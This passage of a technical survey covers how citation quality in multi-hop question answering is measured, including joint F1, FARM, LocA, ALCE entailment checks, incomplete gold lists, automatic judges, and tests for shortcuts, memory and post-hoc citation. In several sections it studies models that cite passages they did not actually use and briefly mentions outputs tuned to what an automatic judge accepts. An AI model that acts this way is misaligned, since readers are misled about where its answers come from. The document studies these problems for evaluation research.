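All of these measures compare a system's output with an annotated list. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) argued that per-question joint F1 can reward evidence that is useless to a person. In their example, a model gives the right answer and cites two sentences, a gold sentence that doesn't contain the answer and an irrelevant one. Joint F1 is 0.5, although the reader can't find the answer in either sentence.

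They also argued that joint F1 can penalize useful evidence. Suppose a model confuses Floris de Voogd with another Floris, names that man's grandfather and cites the passages about his family. If the answer shares no words with the reference answer, joint F1 is zero, even though a reader who checked the citations would see at once that the model had the wrong man.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that don't need gold annotations. The fact-removal score, FARM, tests whether the answer depends on the cited sentences. The researcher removes up to *k* cited sentences, runs the model again and records how often its answer changes. The researcher then does the same with sentences that the model did not cite. The score is:

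FARM = share of answers that change without cited sentences ÷ (1 + share that change without uncited sentences)

For a retrained version of an existing model, removing up to four cited sentences changed 77% of answers, and removing up to four uncited sentences changed 16%. The model's FARM score was therefore 0.77 ÷ 1.16, or 0.66. A perfect score of 1 would mean that removing cited sentences always changed the answer and removing uncited ones never did.

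The answer-location score, LocA, tests whether the answer appears in the cited text:

LocA = share of answers inside the cited sentences ÷ (1 + share outside them)

The same model's answers appeared in the cited sentences 67% of the time and outside them 12% of the time, which gives a LocA of 0.60. The shares don't add up to 100% because some answers come from article titles, which HotpotQA never marks as supporting facts.

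LocA is a poor test of a multi-hop chain. If a model answers "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cites only Matilda's passage, it gets full LocA credit because the answer appears in the cited text, even though nothing cited connects Henry to Floris. FARM could detect this omission, because removing the uncited passage about Floris might change the answer. But if the model always needed both the cited and uncited text, FARM would still be 0.5.

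To find out which scores reflect people's experience, Schuff and colleagues showed 25 HotpotQA questions to 40 participants. Each participant saw answers and supporting sentences from either one of three models or the gold annotations, and judged whether each answer was correct. The first model was the existing one described above. The second selected sentences first and then answered using only those. The third was trained with an extra penalty for answers and evidence that didn't go together.

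The existing model had the highest joint F1 of the three, at 52.51, but participants were worst at judging its answers. Their share of correct judgements was about 9% higher with the model that answered only from selected sentences, which had a joint F1 of 50.71, and about 11% higher with the model trained with the penalty, which had a joint F1 of 49.66. Joint F1 therefore ranked the models in the reverse order of how well participants judged their answers. Participants also accepted wrong answers as right less often with both new models. LocA and FARM with four sentences removed ranked the models correctly by how often participants accepted wrong answers, but not by the overall share of correct judgements.

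Of the standard scores, only supporting-fact recall ranked the models in the same order as the participants' correct judgements. This fits the idea that missing evidence harms a reader more than unnecessary evidence does, and gives some support to the focus on recall in Buchmann and Gurevych's measure. But two of the models had almost identical recall, 85.26% and 85.45%.

The study is good evidence that a higher joint F1 doesn't guarantee more useful citations, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence for any particular replacement for joint F1. The rankings appear to cover only the three models, which have just six possible orders, and Schuff and colleagues compared 19 scores with ten measures of human behaviour, so some scores would have matched by chance. The models were also much less capable than current ones, and they selected sentences instead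 of writing citations into an answer.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what a researcher wants to know about a system:

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers and citations good on the same questions? | Per-question joint F1 | Whether answers or citations caused a low score |
| Are both averages fairly high? | Harmonic joint score | Whether the good citations accompany right answers |
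| How much of the evidence comes with a right answer? | Filtered recall | How many right answers have all of it |
| How many right answers come with all the evidence? | Share of right answers with every gold passage cited | Unnecessary citations |
| How many exactly right answers have exactly the annotated evidence? | Joint exact match ÷ answer exact match | Good answers and citations that differ from the annotation |
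| Does the answer depend on the cited text? | FARM | Whether the cited text proves the answer |
| Does the cited text contain the answer? | LocA | Missing evidence from earlier hops |
| Can people tell right answers from wrong ones? | A user study | Differences too small for the number of participants |

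## When the list of correct passages is incomplete

Citation F1 and filtered recall both count only citations on the gold list as correct. If a model cites a different passage that states the same fact, the script marks the gold passage as missing and the cited passage as unnecessary, even though the reader has all the evidence. Some reported citation failures could therefore be scoring errors.

Suppose the passages supplied with the question about Floris de Voogd include one about Henry I that names Matilda of Brabant as his daughter. The passages about Floris and Henry would then establish the answer as well as the passages about Floris and Matilda do. But the gold list contains only Floris and Matilda, so a model that cites Floris and Henry would get a citation F1 of 0.50. It would get the same score for citing Matilda and a distractor, even though those two passages wouldn't connect Henry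 to Floris.

### Missing passages and duplicate passages

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to fill the gaps in one dataset's list of correct passages. Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, originally marked one supporting passage for each answer. When crowd workers looked for others, the average rose to 1.57 passages per answer.

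Such gaps multiply with each hop. If each hop had an average of 1.57 suitable passages, independently of the other hops, a two-hop question would have about 2.5 complete sets of evidence and a four-hop question about 6. A gold list with one passage per hop contains only one of these sets. This estimate applies to a model that can cite anything in Wikipedia, whereas most of the alternatives are absent from a fixed set of 10 or 20 passages.

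In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on citation scores. They trained models to name source documents from memory, without retrieval, and tested them on questions that each had one gold document. They then used GPT-4.1 to check whether the documents cited by their best 7-billion-parameter model supported its answers. In 7% of examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the gold one.

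That 7% is a small share of all examples but may be a large share of the citations that support the answer. In the paper's main results, a model of the same size, trained by the same method, cited the gold document on 25.7% of these questions. If the model that GPT-4.1 checked was about as accurate, the gold list missed roughly a fifth of that model's supporting citations. But GPT-4.1 compared the documents with the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, so some of the 7% may be wrong answers that another document happened to support. The questions also needed only one fact each, so the figure can't be applied to multi-hop datasets.

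A gold list can also be too long. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, had GPT-5.4 search 553 million web documents for the answers to 57 difficult research questions. It answered 68.42% of them correctly but retrieved only 20.44% of the listed evidence. The list has 6,695 entries, or about 117 documents per question, because its makers included verified duplicates. Vuong and colleagues say recall was low because many documents state the same facts and an agent doesn't need them all.

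Their figures are for retrieved documents, but duplicates would distort citation scores in the same way. If a two-hop question had 117 documents listed as correct and a model cited one of them for each hop, the model's citation recall would be 0.02 and its citation F1 0.03.

Duplicates probably don't explain the whole difference between accuracy and recall. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark the 57 questions came from, GPT-5.4 searched a collection of only about 100,000 documents, answered 94.94% of questions correctly and retrieved 94.47% of the evidence. Its accuracy was much lower on the much larger collection, so relevant documents there were probably harder to find as well as more numerous.

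Scoring by hop would solve both problems. For each hop, the annotation would list every passage that establishes it, and a model would get credit for citing any one of them. For the question about Floris, his own passage would cover the first hop, and either Matilda's or Henry's would cover the second. MuSiQue already labels its passages by hop, so researchers could add alternatives to its existing list.

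### Whether missing passages explain the failures on MuSiQue

Buchmann and Gurevych chose their datasets partly because they considered the listed evidence complete. MuSiQue's list may be incomplete, because its distractors are supporting paragraphs from other questions, and one of them could state a fact that the current question also needs. For example, a distractor about a Belfast musician might mention that the city is in Northern Ireland, which is the middle hop of the question about Billy Giles.

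Counting the answers that cite unlisted passages can limit how much this matters, because an unlisted passage can make up for a missing gold passage only if the model cited it. A model that cites only Matilda's passage hasn't found another source for Floris's parents, so its evidence is incomplete no matter how many alternatives the gold list left out.

Buchmann and Gurevych found that models tended to cite too few passages when an answer needed several. GPT-5.2 rarely cited passages outside the gold list, so valid passages missing from the list can't explain much of its 30% citation failure rate on MuSiQue. They could explain more of the failures of a weaker model that cites many passages outside the list.

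### Testing whether the cited text supports the answer

A researcher can check whether the cited text supports the answer instead of comparing citations with a list. The usual standard is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Buchmann and Gurevych summarise as requiring that the statement be true "according to" the evidence. AIS doesn't test whether the source is right.

Bohnet and colleagues applied AIS by asking people whether they could understand all of each answer and whether the source fully supported it. An answer passed if most raters said yes to both. Bohnet and colleagues preferred this to a gold list because a question can have many acceptable answers, each with many supporting passages. They also used a language model to automate the check and found that its results correlated strongly with human ratings.

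But their task allowed only one passage per answer. Neither Floris's passage nor Matilda's is enough by itself, so multi-hop answers need a test that evaluates several passages together.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced such a test as part of a benchmark called ALCE. It uses a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and determines whether the first entails the second. The procedure is:

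1. Divide the response into sentences and treat each as a statement with its own citations, up to a maximum of three.
2. Join all the passages cited for a statement and give them to the inference model. Citation recall is 1 if the joined text entails the statement, and 0 if it doesn't or if there are no citations.
3. Test each citation for redundancy. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't entail the statement and the other cited passages still entail it without that one.
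4. Give a citation a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise give it 0.
5. Average recall over all statements and precision over all citations.

Suppose a model writes "Floris de Voogd's maternal grandfather was Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cites the passages on Floris and Matilda. Together, the passages entail the statement, so recall is 1. Neither entails it alone, but both are needed, so the redundancy test correctly keeps both passages in the chain and precision is 1.

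The table compares the two methods on this question, assuming the inference model makes no mistakes. "Henry" means the passage that names Matilda as Henry's daughter.

| Model's answer | Passages cited | Do they prove the answer? | Citation F1 from the gold list | ALCE recall | ALCE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry I | Floris, Matilda | Yes | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Henry I | Matilda | No | 0.67 | 0 | 0.00 |
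| Henry I | Floris, Henry | Yes | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Henry I | Floris, Matilda, irrelevant distractor | Yes | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Henry I | Floris, Matilda, Henry | Yes | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Floris IV | Floris, Matilda | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

ALCE recall is right in every row, because it accepts the alternative passage and rejects both the incomplete chain and the wrong answer. Citation F1 scores the incomplete chain higher than the complete proof that uses Henry's passage.

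ALCE precision is misleading when the model cites both the Matilda and Henry passages for the same hop. The remaining citations still support the answer if either passage is removed, so the test marks both as irrelevant, even though removing both would leave no source for Matilda's father. A useful second source therefore lowers precision more than an irrelevant passage does.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalises some passages that partly support a statement. They describe a better rule from an earlier study with human annotators. It accepts a partly supporting passage if the cited passages together support the statement and none does so alone. All three citations would pass under that rule. Gao and colleagues left it out because no existing model could recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried using it for this.

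In a related example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it. ALCE marks the second passage as redundant, although a reader might find it useful. *ALiiCE* instead breaks sentences into smaller claims and checks each separately.

The choice of precision rule can change the score a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored one set of GPT-3.5 outputs at 39.54% for precision under ALCE and 72.33% under the paper's own measure. Recall differed much less, at 23.69% and 26.11%.

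A model can also get excellent ALCE citation scores without answering well. Gao and colleagues tried returning the first retrieved passage as the response and citing that passage. The responses scored 99.4% on both citation recall and precision but included only 35.1% of the required short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Evaluations that use entailment scores therefore need a separate measure of correctness, as do those that use gold lists.

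### How often automatic judges are wrong

Real inference models make mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's judgments matched human annotations 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. People agreed with only 66.1% of its judgments that a citation was irrelevant. None of the ALCE datasets tests multi-hop reasoning, so these figures come from easier cases than the question about Floris.

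The judge's errors also matter more when a system uses the judge to improve its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four responses to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On one dataset, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-rated recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from choosing responses that the judge overrated.

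Multi-hop answers are harder to judge because the judge has to link the passages, as the model did. It must find Floris's mother in one passage, recognise her in another and combine the two relations into "maternal grandfather". A judge that relies on matching words might accept Matilda's passage alone, since it contains Henry's name and title. Joining passages also makes the text longer, and *ALiiCE* notes that the joined text can exceed the inference model's limit, so that part of the evidence is cut off.

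Hu, Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024). They took chains of facts from a public database and had ChatGPT turn them into short passages. To create incomplete evidence, they deleted one fact from a chain, which is equivalent to citing Matilda without Floris. They then asked 25 automatic judges to label the evidence as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant.

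GPT-4, without any examples in its prompt, scored 0.685 when one passage was enough and 0.451 when the answer needed a chain of passages. With examples, it scored 0.745 and 0.492. Buchmann and Gurevych cite this work as evidence that judges' accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases, and give this as one reason they used gold lists. The judges had four labels to choose from, so 50% is a better result than it would be with two. A judge that always answered "supportive" would have been right on about 28% of the full test set.

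Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, did not show this drop, scoring 0.566 on single passages and 0.579 on chains. Five small models that Hu and colleagues trained on their own examples reached 0.82 to 0.85 on chains, though they did better on single passages.

The direction of the errors is a bigger concern for studies of citation failure. Judges often labelled partial evidence as full support. On 200 answers with partial evidence, people found that the citations supported 58% of the component facts, while GPT-4 accepted 84%. A judge like this would count many incomplete chains as complete. The trained models erred in the other direction, accepting only 18% or 19%.

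Training a judge on one dataset also didn't make it reliable on another. Vicuna-13B, one of these trained models, scored 0.93 on the artificial examples but only 0.38 on 215 real, human-labelled ALCE outputs. Further training on a few of the real examples raised its score to 0.52.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, found the same problem more widely. They tested eight automatic scorers on human-labelled answers from several datasets and measured each scorer's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

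One inference model was the best scorer on short answers, at 0.904, but fell to 0.531 on a dataset of long answers. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning between two texts, rose from 0.692 on the short answers to 0.909 on the long ones. Length alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the inference model was the best scorer on another dataset of long answers. Ding and colleagues also chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on a fourth, where it scored an average of 0.172 below the best available scorer.

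Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model from Anthropic, was steadier when prompted to act as a judge, with scores from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Agreement between two such judges also does not show that they are right. On 160 answers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with people (about 0.47).

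These results don't show how well current models judge multi-hop citations. Ding and colleagues used HotpotQA only to test whether a scorer ranked a relevant paragraph first. Their inference model did so 97.9% of the time, but finding one gold paragraph is much easier than recognising whether a chain is complete.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A researcher can partly correct for a judge's mistakes by having people label a sample of the same system's answers. Suppose the sample shows that the judge accepts 90% of complete chains and 30% of incomplete ones. If 70% of a model's right answers actually have complete evidence, the judge will report:

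0.90 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72

That is close to the truth, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If training raised the true share to 90%, the judge would report 84%, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. The true share can be recovered by reversing the calculation:

true share = (reported share − share of incomplete chains accepted) ÷ (share of complete chains accepted − share of incomplete chains accepted)

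For the 84% result, this gives (0.84 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.90. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change if training teaches the model to write what the judge accepts.

### When to use each method

Gold lists suit datasets such as MuSiQue, where the passages are fixed and the annotation covers every hop. They take almost no effort to apply and give the same result every time. Researchers can also use them to tell a partial chain from a complete one, provided they count complete sets instead of averaging F1. Entailment checks are better for web search and long reports, where nobody can list all the acceptable sources in advance.

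On a multi-hop dataset, a researcher can combine the list of gold passages with a check of the cited passages' joined text. A right answer that cites every gold passage counts as a citation success. One that omits a gold passage and cites nothing outside the list counts as a failure, assuming that every listed passage is necessary. Only answers that omit a gold passage and cite an unlisted one need a check of the joined text. For the question about Floris, this method would accept an answer that cites the passages on Floris and Matilda, reject one that cites only Matilda's, and send one that cites those on Floris and Henry to a person or an automatic judge.

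## Right answers that do not depend on the cited passages

Even when a right answer cites every gold passage, the model may not have needed those passages. It may have guessed the answer from one of them or learned it in training, then cited whatever looked suitable. Citation scores can't detect this because they are based on the finished answer. To test for it, researchers change or remove some of the text, run the model again and see whether its answer or citations change. These experiments measure whether the output depends on the passages, not how many right answers have incomplete citations.

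### Answers that one passage gives away

Suppose only one of the passages supplied with the question about Floris de Voogd names a woman's father, and that woman is Matilda. A model would be using disconnected reasoning if it answered "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" because he is the only candidate for a maternal grandfather, without finding out who Floris's mother was.

A model can find all the gold passages without connecting the facts in them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another mentions India's independence in that year. A model should use the date in the first passage to find the second. But if only one passage mentions the Cold War and only one mentions a country becoming independent,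 the model can find each one separately. It would then give the right answer and cite both gold passages without comparing the dates.

Trivedi and colleagues designed a test of how much a model can score in this way. For a question with two gold passages, it works as follows:

1. Remove the first gold passage and record the model's answer, its confidence and the passages it selects as evidence.
2. Put that passage back, remove the second one and record the same things.
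3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and merge the two lists of evidence.
4. Score the result against the reference answer and the gold list.

The model never has both gold passages at once, so it can't link them. To estimate how much of its ordinary score could come from disconnected reasoning, the researchers take the lower of its ordinary and test scores on each question, then average across questions. Longer chains allow more shortcuts, so the researchers try every way of dividing the gold passages into two groups (three ways for three passages, seven for four) and keep the highest score.

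XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning, which does not link facts, could explain all but 17.5 points of it. A much simpler model, based on HotpotQA's 2018 baseline, scored 60.2, with about the same number of points left unexplained. On a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler model, but only 3 of those points came from linking facts. Most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning therefore came from better use of shortcuts.

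The evidence scores were even easier to reach without linking passages. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on sets with a gold paragraph missing, and its merged evidence lists still had a paragraph-level F1 of 91.2. A high citation F1 on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a model linked the passages it cited.

The test was checked on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not combine information across paragraphs. This model still reached an answer F1 of 67.4, and its score on the test was almost the same, as expected.

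The test could overestimate disconnected reasoning if a distractor contained the same fact as the removed gold passage. A manual check of 115 distractors found two (1.7%) that could replace a gold passage. HotpotQA supplies eight distractors with each question, so at that rate about 13% of questions would have at least one replacement. That is too few to explain the result, but it suggests that HotpotQA's gold list has some gaps.

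Facts a model memorized in training are a bigger problem for the test. If a model learned that the Cold War started in 1947, it can link that date to India's independence even when the passage is missing, and the test wrongly counts this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this. It probably mattered little for XLNet, but current models have memorized far more, so the test can't easily separate shortcuts from memory. The test also shows only what a model can do with a passage missing, and the model may still have linked the passages when it had both.

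### Questions that resist shortcuts

Adding hops doesn't prevent shortcuts. In their paper on MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues explain why with a model. Suppose a system answers each hop correctly with probability *p*, and can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If it follows all *n* hops, it succeeds with probability at most *pⁿ*, which falls as the chain grows, but its chance of guessing the last hop stays at *r*.

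If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, following the chain succeeds 64% of the time for two hops, 51% for three and 41% for four. At four hops, the system does better by guessing, which succeeds 50% of the time. A dataset therefore has to make *r* small. MuSiQue's filter, which is run with the linking names blanked out, is meant to do this.

One HotpotQA question that would have failed this filter asks which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The reader is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut and then look for his best-known novel. But the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so the reader can answer without identifying the author. In a better version, the paragraphs mention three people known for novels, and the reader has to work out which one wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

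The distractors help to create this competition. Trivedi and colleagues found them by searching with the single-hop questions after removing the intermediate answers. A search for "Who succeeded ___?" tends to find passages about other successions, which offer several plausible answers. The training set also shares no single-hop questions, answers or gold paragraphs with the validation and test sets, so a model can't succeed by remembering its training examples.

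With these steps, a model that read only one paragraph had an answer F1 about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the finished validation set, 79.0% of the later questions in each pair passed, compared with 26.5% of the original candidates. About a fifth failed, so even in MuSiQue some right answers don't require every link.

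Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tried to create questions, called CRUMQs, that models could not answer through shortcuts or from memory. Each question draws on two to six chunks of text, at least one of them from a recent news or scientific article that the tested models had probably not seen in training. A language model wrote the questions and did most of the checking.

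Liu and colleagues ran the removal test of Trivedi and colleagues on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They divided each model's F1 with the gold text missing by its ordinary F1 and called the ratio "cheatability". Answer cheatability reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of questions about news, but was no higher than 23.6% on CRUMQs. The largest reduction in cheatability they report is 81.0%.

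That figure is a comparison with MultiHop-RAG, so it doesn't show that CRUMQs resist shortcuts better than MuSiQue does. The new questions were also much harder. Even with all the necessary text supplied, the best answer score was 31.9, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. Some of that difficulty may come from flawed questions, since people reviewed only a subset. Harder questions don't necessarily produce a low ratio, though, because the ratio compares each model with its own ordinary score. The protection against answering from memory will weaken as developers train new models on text that was recent in 2025.

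### Answers from memory

A model can also reach a right answer without using any passage, if it knows every fact in the chain and can combine them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how well models combine facts when they answer without writing out any reasoning. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. For example, finding the birth year of the director of *Jaws* takes two hops. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between two entities that should have been two hops apart.

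The experiments covered models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families in three conditions. In the first, the facts were only in the model's memory, and a chain of facts counted only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each one. In the second, the facts were only in the prompt, with invented names so that memory couldn't help. In the third, the prompt gave the same kinds of facts under their real names, so the model could use both memory and the prompt. In the second and third conditions, the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

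The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory alone, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. They answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones correctly from the prompt alone. At six hops, accuracy was 2% to 6% from memory, 4% to 29% from the prompt and 36% to 71% with both.

If other models behave similarly, memory alone should explain a smaller share of right answers as chains get longer. One exception is that a model can sometimes guess the last fact. When asked for the currency used where Billy Giles died, for example, a model could reasonably guess "pound sterling" from his name alone. Detkov and colleagues removed many such shortcuts, but other datasets may still contain them.

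The other exception is step-by-step reasoning. A model that first writes "Floris's mother was Matilda of Brabant" then only has to answer a single-hop question about Matilda's father. The models in the experiment could recall each fact separately, so some of them could probably have answered many more questions if they had written down the steps. The 12% limit therefore shouldn't be applied to current models that reason before answering.

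A passage can also be unnecessary when the model remembers only part of the chain. To answer the question about Billy Giles, a model may need to read that he died in Belfast, but it almost certainly knows that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and which currency people use there. It could then reach the answer from only one of the three gold passages.

Suppose a model knows each fact with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that it knows the whole chain falls with each hop, but the chance that it knows at least one fact rises:

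| Hops | Knows every fact | Knows at least one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 25% | 75% |
| Three | 13% | 88% |
| Four | 6% | 94% |

On longer questions, a model is less likely to answer entirely from memory but more likely to use memory in place of one passage. Detkov and colleagues' models were highly accurate when they had both sources, which suggests that models do combine memory with what they read. Buchmann and Gurevych found that models' citations were better on MuSiQue questions they could answer from memory, although one might expect models to leave out citations for facts they already know.

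### When memory and the passages disagree

If a model knows a fact and also has a passage that states it, its answer is the same whichever one it uses. To find out which it used, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, take a value that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, change it throughout the passages and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the new value, and its memory if it repeats the original.

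They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one version of Meta's Llama on factual questions, with about 420 to 500 usable answers from each model:

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
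| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for remembered answers as for answers taken from the passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. Every citation for a remembered answer was also wrong in this test, because the researchers had removed the original value from all the passages.

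The share of answers from memory depends on how far the new date is from the old one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200 years. The model seems to have rejected implausible dates more often. Small changes are probably more like the errors and updates in real documents, so the lower figure may be more useful.

The test may also underestimate the influence of memory. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value but added that the source appeared to be wrong and gave a different value from memory. Abbas and colleagues don't count these as answers from memory, because the model reported the value in the passages. But these answers show that the model was comparing the passages with its memory. With unaltered passages, there would have been no conflict, and more of the answers might have come from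 memory.

### Citations added after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, looked for signs of post-rationalisation by planting a model's own words in other passages. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer with citations, and questions from Natural Questions. The test has three steps:

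1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites sources for particular phrases.
2. The researchers add one of those phrases, usually about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. They run the model again and check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same phrase.

For example, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

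The results depended on which passage received the words:

| Altered passage | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Altered passage cited | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The last column counts only the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase. Wallat and colleagues describe the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure measures how often the model cited a passage that they had altered to attract a citation, not how often its ordinary citations were unfaithful. Command R+ cited about three passages per phrase on average and could add the altered one without dropping any others. In the *Rocky* example, the extra citation lowers precision but leaves the evidence complete.

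Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answer. When they gave the model only the altered passage, it reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when they gave it passages it had originally cited. The planted words therefore helped in some cases but usually weren't enough. The rate for the original passages may be low because some of those citations were also unfaithful, or because the model's wording changed.

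### Measuring the effect of the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a stricter format, in which every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

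They also added a control condition, because a model might cite a passage even without the planted words. They compare the same set of passages with and without those words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate must be zero because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and with fixed settings the model gives its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers measured a control rate of 0.2%.

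The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited all 69 such passages before the planting and 58 of them (84%) somewhere in its answer afterwards. The attributable rate is therefore −16%, although the 84% alone would suggest severe post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the rate on this dataset was 13%. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the same phrase, so citations elsewhere in the answer don't explain their 55%.

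Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. They compare the original model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
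| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Planting four words moved about one citation in seven on NQ and HAGRID. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, perhaps because its passages come from the wider web instead of Wikipedia or because its answers are longer. A rate measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for the same model on another.

Training rewarded the agents for correct final answers and, for R-Search, also for steps in its search. No reward depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used. No agent showed a statistically reliable improvement, and R-Search was reliably worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points.

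The design had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. On NQ and HAGRID, a drop that large would cut the original rate roughly in half. The experiment gives good evidence against a large improvement on those datasets, but it could have missed a reduction from 14% to 11%. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, though they had been trained to search for more. They might cite differently when they choose what to read. The result doesn't apply to training that rewards citations directly.

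### What a moved citation shows

A citation that follows four copied words shows that the model's choice of source is sensitive to wording, but not where the answer came from. The model might have taken the answer from the article about Heath Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words, in which case the answer depended on a passage and only the citation was wrong. Or it might have already known the answer, and the planting test would give the same result.

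Khan and Bhuyan point out that citing the altered passage could instead be a clumsy way of following the instructions. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the planted words put the answer in the altered passage. They always put the words at the end of the passage, so position may also have had some effect. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, because a model answering from memory could keep choosing the same suitable passage.

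None of these datasets measures the effect of hop count. QAMPARI's questions have many answers spread across several paragraphs, but those answers don't form a chain in which each fact leads to the next. The results therefore can't show whether post-rationalisation is more common on longer chains, or whether it is more likely for the first passage or the last.

The closest evidence is about written reasoning steps, not citations. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju (2026) gave two small models artificial lookup questions with two to six hops. At the point where a model wrote an intermediate result, Bhupatiraju replaced the model's internal activations with those from a run that had a different result, then checked whether the final answer changed as predicted. For Qwen3-1.7B, the answer changed as predicted in 68% of cases at two hops but only 30% at six. For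 the larger Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed fairly steady.

The usual method, which edits the written reasoning and observes the answer, gave a rate 11.4 points higher than the internal test on the same questions. Tests that edit passages may have a similar bias, although Bhupatiraju did not study citations.

### Why an unused passage can get a perfect score

Suppose a model answers "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cites the passages about Floris and Matilda. It could have produced this output in several ways:

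- It found Matilda's name in Floris's passage and her father's name in hers.
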